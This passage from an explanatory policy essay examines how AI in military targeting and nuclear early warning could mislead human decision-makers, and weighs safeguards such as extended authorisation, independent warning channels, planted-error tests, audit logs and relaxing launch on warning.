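Extending authorisation could also make it fairer to hold people responsible. An officer who approves a strike because of a wrong label may have had no way to discover the error, and the commander who set the software's threshold may never have approved a strike. Amoroso and colleagues want armed forces to define who is responsible for what when they design, deploy and use the software. For example, a named commander could be required to approve the threshold and answer for the strikes that followed. That commander would have days to examine the evidence, unlike an officer with 20 seconds per target.

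They also raise the little-studied legal question of whether a state can plead self-defence if it sincerely but wrongly believed it was under attack. If so, a government might excuse a mistaken strike by blaming its warning software. Requiring someone to vouch for the software in advance would make it easier to ask whether the government's belief was reasonable. A court case would do little good after a nuclear war, so the argument from responsibility matters more for conventional strikes.

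The argument from selection is that whoever chooses what a decision-maker sees partly chooses the outcome. For example, software might score ten responses to an attack and show the president only the top three, all nuclear. The president can choose freely among those three but may never think of the other seven, which might include waiting. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that computer-generated menus will leave out creative solutions that a person might suggest.

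The way a menu presents its options may also affect the decision. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments on support for nuclear strikes among nearly 3,000 Americans. Comparing options was one of several psychological influences that increased support for a strike. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose. Presidents are presumably subject to some of the same influences, so a program that prints a projected death toll beside each option could push a president towards a nuclear strike without recommending one. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current AI systems could cause a nuclear war by amplifying such blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information.

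Human staff also decide what a president sees. Planners reduced the American list of nuclear strikes to a short menu long before anyone proposed using AI. The selection argument therefore isn't a general reason to prefer people, but it does support having somebody review the discarded options before the shortlist goes to the president, so that the president can ask that person what is missing. Requiring every list to include waiting would take almost no effort.

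### The Heritage Foundation's case for AI advice

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that AI should advise the humans who decide whether to launch. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, agrees that no responsible government can let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. He wants the Pentagon to use AI to forecast how an enemy would react to an attack.

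In his example, American planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model estimates a 68% chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that it would do nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the Guam base, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. A planner who considered only the most likely outcome would expect a conventional war. But the total chance of a nuclear response is 12%, which many presidents would consider far too high, and vague phrases such as "unlikely to escalate" can hide a risk of that size.

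Peters wants commanders to treat the model as one input among several. He thinks that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be "irresponsible not to use" it. But it is hard to find out whether it can. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to ensuring such systems are safe. Small probabilities are especially hard to test. To tell whether events that a model rates at 2% actually happen 6% of the time, researchers would need data from well over a hundred comparable crises, and there haven't been that many.

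Nobody knows how accurate human forecasters are in a nuclear crisis either, so the model's unknown accuracy isn't a reason to ignore it altogether. But "2%" looks more exact than a staff officer's guess. Planners could test that figure by changing one assumption at a time, such as what the Chinese leader thinks is at stake. If the 2% became 15%, they would know not to rely on it.

Peters also says people should never let AI determine targets or courses of action. That limit is hard to maintain if a commander asks the model which strike is least likely to cause escalation and discards the others. His proposal satisfies a rule that covers only the launch decision. An extended rule would also require that someone be able to examine the model's assumptions and see the options it ranked lowest.

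### Fewer false alarms and more time

Good software might prevent more mistakes than it causes. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the American defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for signs of a faulty sensor in its readings. The false alarm of June 1980 came from a faulty communications chip, so software would have had to monitor that equipment as well to detect the fault.

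Such software could make a warning system safer even if people trusted it too much. Suppose officers receive ten false alarms a year and wrongly accept 1% of them, which is one mistake every ten years. New software removes nine of the ten, but the officers become careless and wrongly accept 5% of those that remain. They then make one mistake every 20 years. The software would make things worse only if they accepted more than 10% of the remaining alarms. That is possible, because any false alarm that gets past good software is likely to be unusually convincing.

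Software would also give leaders more time only if checking its conclusion took less time than the software saved. Amoroso and colleagues argue that checking could use up all the time saved. People can't tell from a high accuracy rate in tests whether a particular alarm is one of the rare errors, and it is often hard to find out why the software reached its conclusion. If people need six minutes to assess an alarm and the software needs one, a four-minute check reduces the saving from five minutes to one, and a seven-minute check makes the whole process two minutes slower than it would be without the software.

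Some outputs are easier to check than others, though. If the software reports that a particular radar is faulty, an officer can telephone the radar station. No one can so easily check an 87% probability of attack that the software has calculated from hundreds of signals. A country could therefore use AI to give reasons to doubt an alarm but not to increase confidence in one. An AI error might then delay the response to a real attack, but it couldn't make a false alarm more convincing. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, similarly wants countries to use AI to create more time for decisions instead of making them faster.

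### Delay, routine approval and blame

If people had to approve every step, they would soon stop paying attention. Suppose a filter discards 10,000 signals a day and someone must approve each discard. At five seconds each, the approvals would take almost 14 hours, and nearly all of them would be correct.

It would take far less work for a person to approve the filter's rules and check a random sample of what it discards. If one discard in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who carefully examines 100 a day will find a mistake about every ten days. This probably wouldn't catch the one real missile that the filter discards today, but it could reveal a bad filter before a crisis. The amount of checking should depend on how dangerous a mistake would be. The Federation of American Scientists memo notes that using AI to model ageing warheads carries much less operational risk than using it in early warning.

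Ben Green makes a deeper objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. Requiring oversight can therefore legitimise a bad system, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the software. Extending authorisation could make this worse by replacing one ineffective reviewer with several.

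Before the public reviews the plan, Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. Armed forces couldn't publish everything about a targeting system, but they could give the evidence to legislators or auditors with security clearance. Green's objection is a good reason to reject any untested approval step, but it isn't a reason to keep only the final approval, which may work just as badly.

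In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame. If armed forces extended authorisation carelessly, a junior analyst who approved a filter's output could take the blame for a war. To avoid this, responsibility should go to people who can change the working conditions. For example, a commander who gives an analyst 20 seconds per target should answer for what the analyst misses.

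### Rivals who may not comply

A country that insists on careful checks may face an enemy that doesn't. Toyo Keizai warns that if one country builds AI into the decision to attack, others will have to follow or accept the risk of defeat. An international agreement might help, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that arms control agreements built over decades have collapsed. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026.

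Some parts of an extended requirement would be worth having whatever rivals did. For example, a country with a separate source of warning data is less likely to start a war by mistake, even if no other country has one. Slower decisions are a disadvantage in air defence and perhaps in fast conventional campaigns, but they might help in a nuclear crisis. The Future of Life Institute describes "artificial escalation", in which each side's AI reacts to moves that the other side's AI produced, and each reaction prompts another. Human checks on one side could interrupt that cycle, although they would also leave that side less time to respond to a real attack.

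### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers check the software's labels, and each catches 80% of the wrong ones. If they miss errors independently, 4% of the wrong labels (20% of 20%) get past both. If the second reviewer just repeats the first one's answer, 20% get through, the same as with one reviewer.

Real reviewers will usually fall somewhere in between. Two reviewers might work separately but look at the same screen, which lacks the evidence needed to catch 10 out of every 100 errors. If each reviewer catches 80 of the other 90, together they miss about one of those 90, plus all 10 that can't be caught from the screen.

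| How the second reviewer works | Errors that pass both reviewers |
|---|---|
| Judges independently, with independent evidence | 4% |
| Judges independently, but from a screen that hides one error in ten | About 11% |
| Repeats the first reviewer's answer half the time and judges independently otherwise | 12% |
| Always repeats the first reviewer's answer | 20% |

In the second row, even a hundred conscientious reviewers would let 10% through. Changing the screen or giving one reviewer a different source would help more than adding a third reviewer.

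A declaration by a group of Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, calls for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. A second person could restrain a reckless president, but would be much less help in a false alarm if both had read the same AI summary.

Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay warning that the CIA, the State Department and the armed services will probably rely on the same AI models. Several agencies could then appear to confirm a claim that came from one model's mistake.

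A second check also blocks more correct labels. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of them and either can block an attack, almost 10% are blocked. That may be worthwhile for a list of buildings, but it could be fatal for a crew under missile attack.

### Eight designs

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The table lists eight designs that could do this, though some of their proposers want something slightly different, as explained below.

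| Design | Error it could catch | Main cost | Who proposes it or something close |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in the final attack assessment | An AI flaw that makes several sensors seem to agree | A slower and possibly less accurate assessment | Kimball |
| A warning channel without AI | The same flaw, or an AI system that has failed | Extra equipment and trained staff | Higgins |
| Judging before seeing the advice | A wrong label that a person would have spotted unaided | Some extra time on every case | Researchers cited by Holbrook and colleagues |
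| Showing raw data and uncertainty | A confident label based on weak or old evidence | Too much information | Amoroso and colleagues |
| Minimum review times | Mistakes that people approve without looking | Fewer targets, or less time for later steps | Amoroso and colleagues, the Nobel laureates |
| Tests with planted errors | A review that has become a formality | Staff time, and the risk of a planted error escaping | Federation of American Scientists |
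| Records | A fault that keeps recurring | Analysts' time and some loss of secrecy | Kimball, the Senate Armed Services Committee |
| Relaxing launch on warning | Any false warning of a missile attack | Possible loss of missiles in silos | Kimball, Perry and Collina |

**No AI in the final assessment.** *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) calls for keeping early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and for excluding AI from the selection of nuclear targets. Disconnecting the AI would prevent a machine from starting a launch, but a person could still read a wrong label from the AI and pass it on. Barring AI from the final attack assessment goes further, because the responsible officer would have to decide whether an attack was under way without an AI assessment. This would achieve little if AI had already filtered the data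 that the officer used. Such filtering could be hard to avoid in the United States. The paper quotes Admiral Correll, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", including the interpretation of large data streams.

**A warning channel without AI.** Higgins wants warning systems to keep working if the AI fails, and wants decision-makers always to be able to check its conclusions against independent sources. The direct sensor lines that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 served a similar purpose. Staff would need regular practice reading the raw data to be able to use this second channel in an emergency, and a rule for what to do when the two channels give different results. Higgins also suggests a cheaper safeguard, running several algorithms trained on different data. But there is so little real data from nuclear conflict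 that the different datasets might all come from similar simulations, and the algorithms could make the same mistakes.

**Judging before seeing the advice.** An analyst could look at a recent satellite photograph and write down what the building is before the software shows its label. This might well have helped at Minab, where the photographs showed a playground. The drone experiment suggests, though, that the analyst must be able to go back to the evidence after disagreeing with the software.

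**Showing raw data and uncertainty.** In 2011 Barack Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The essay that Head Topics summarises describes a hypothetical AI system that turns their views into a probability of 63.7%, which would look precise but hide who disagreed and why. Showing a leader everything would create the flood of information that Slovic and Lin fear, so it would be better to show a few facts that could change the decision, such as the date of the newest photograph and the most important evidence against the label.

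**Minimum review times.** Amoroso and colleagues suggest designing software to slow people down when they make high-stakes judgments. The software should also require officers to open the evidence, because they could otherwise wait for the minimum time to pass without reading it. The delay is a much greater drawback for nuclear warning. In a 15-minute attack, a five-minute minimum review would take up almost half of the roughly 12 minutes available before a launch from silos.

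**Tests with planted errors.** The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on the software. Testers could also plant wrong labels and count how many the operators catch. They would need to plant many, because an operator who catches 16 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. Giving two operators the same 100 errors would also show whether they judge independently. If each catches about 80, roughly four should get past both when they are independent, and about 20 when one copies the other.

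Tests of a single program may miss failures that arise when several things go wrong together. The European Leadership Network (2026) developed a self-assessment framework for nuclear command that covers AI alongside cyber operations, deepfakes and three other technologies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that every nuclear-armed country conduct safety reviews that take AI into account. Shanahan considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis. Tests can therefore identify reviewers who are poor safeguards, but they cannot guarantee that those who pass will perform well in a war.

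A log could record the software's advice, the reviewer's first judgment and the evidence the reviewer opened. It wouldn't prevent the first bad strike, but if reviewers changed their answers to match the software in nearly every disagreement, an auditor would know that the review was adding little. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly to a standing international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits to check that they follow good practice. Governments will be reluctant to tell such a group where their software fails, but national auditors could see more.

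**Relaxing launch on warning.** Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. If a president waits to see whether warheads land, a false warning cannot cause a launch, whether the fault is in a sensor, a chip or an AI model. This is the only one of the eight designs that doesn't depend on somebody noticing the error. It would also make most of the others less burdensome, because a president with several hours to decide can easily spare five minutes for a review.

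Waiting for a nuclear explosion before launching would put missiles in silos at risk if the attack is real. A state could adopt this policy without its rivals' agreement, though they might not believe that it had. The policy would not help air-defence crews or people approving lists of targets. Even in a nuclear crisis, software could mislead a president who had waited, because after an explosion the president would need to know who was responsible and what forces remained, and AI might supply much of that information.
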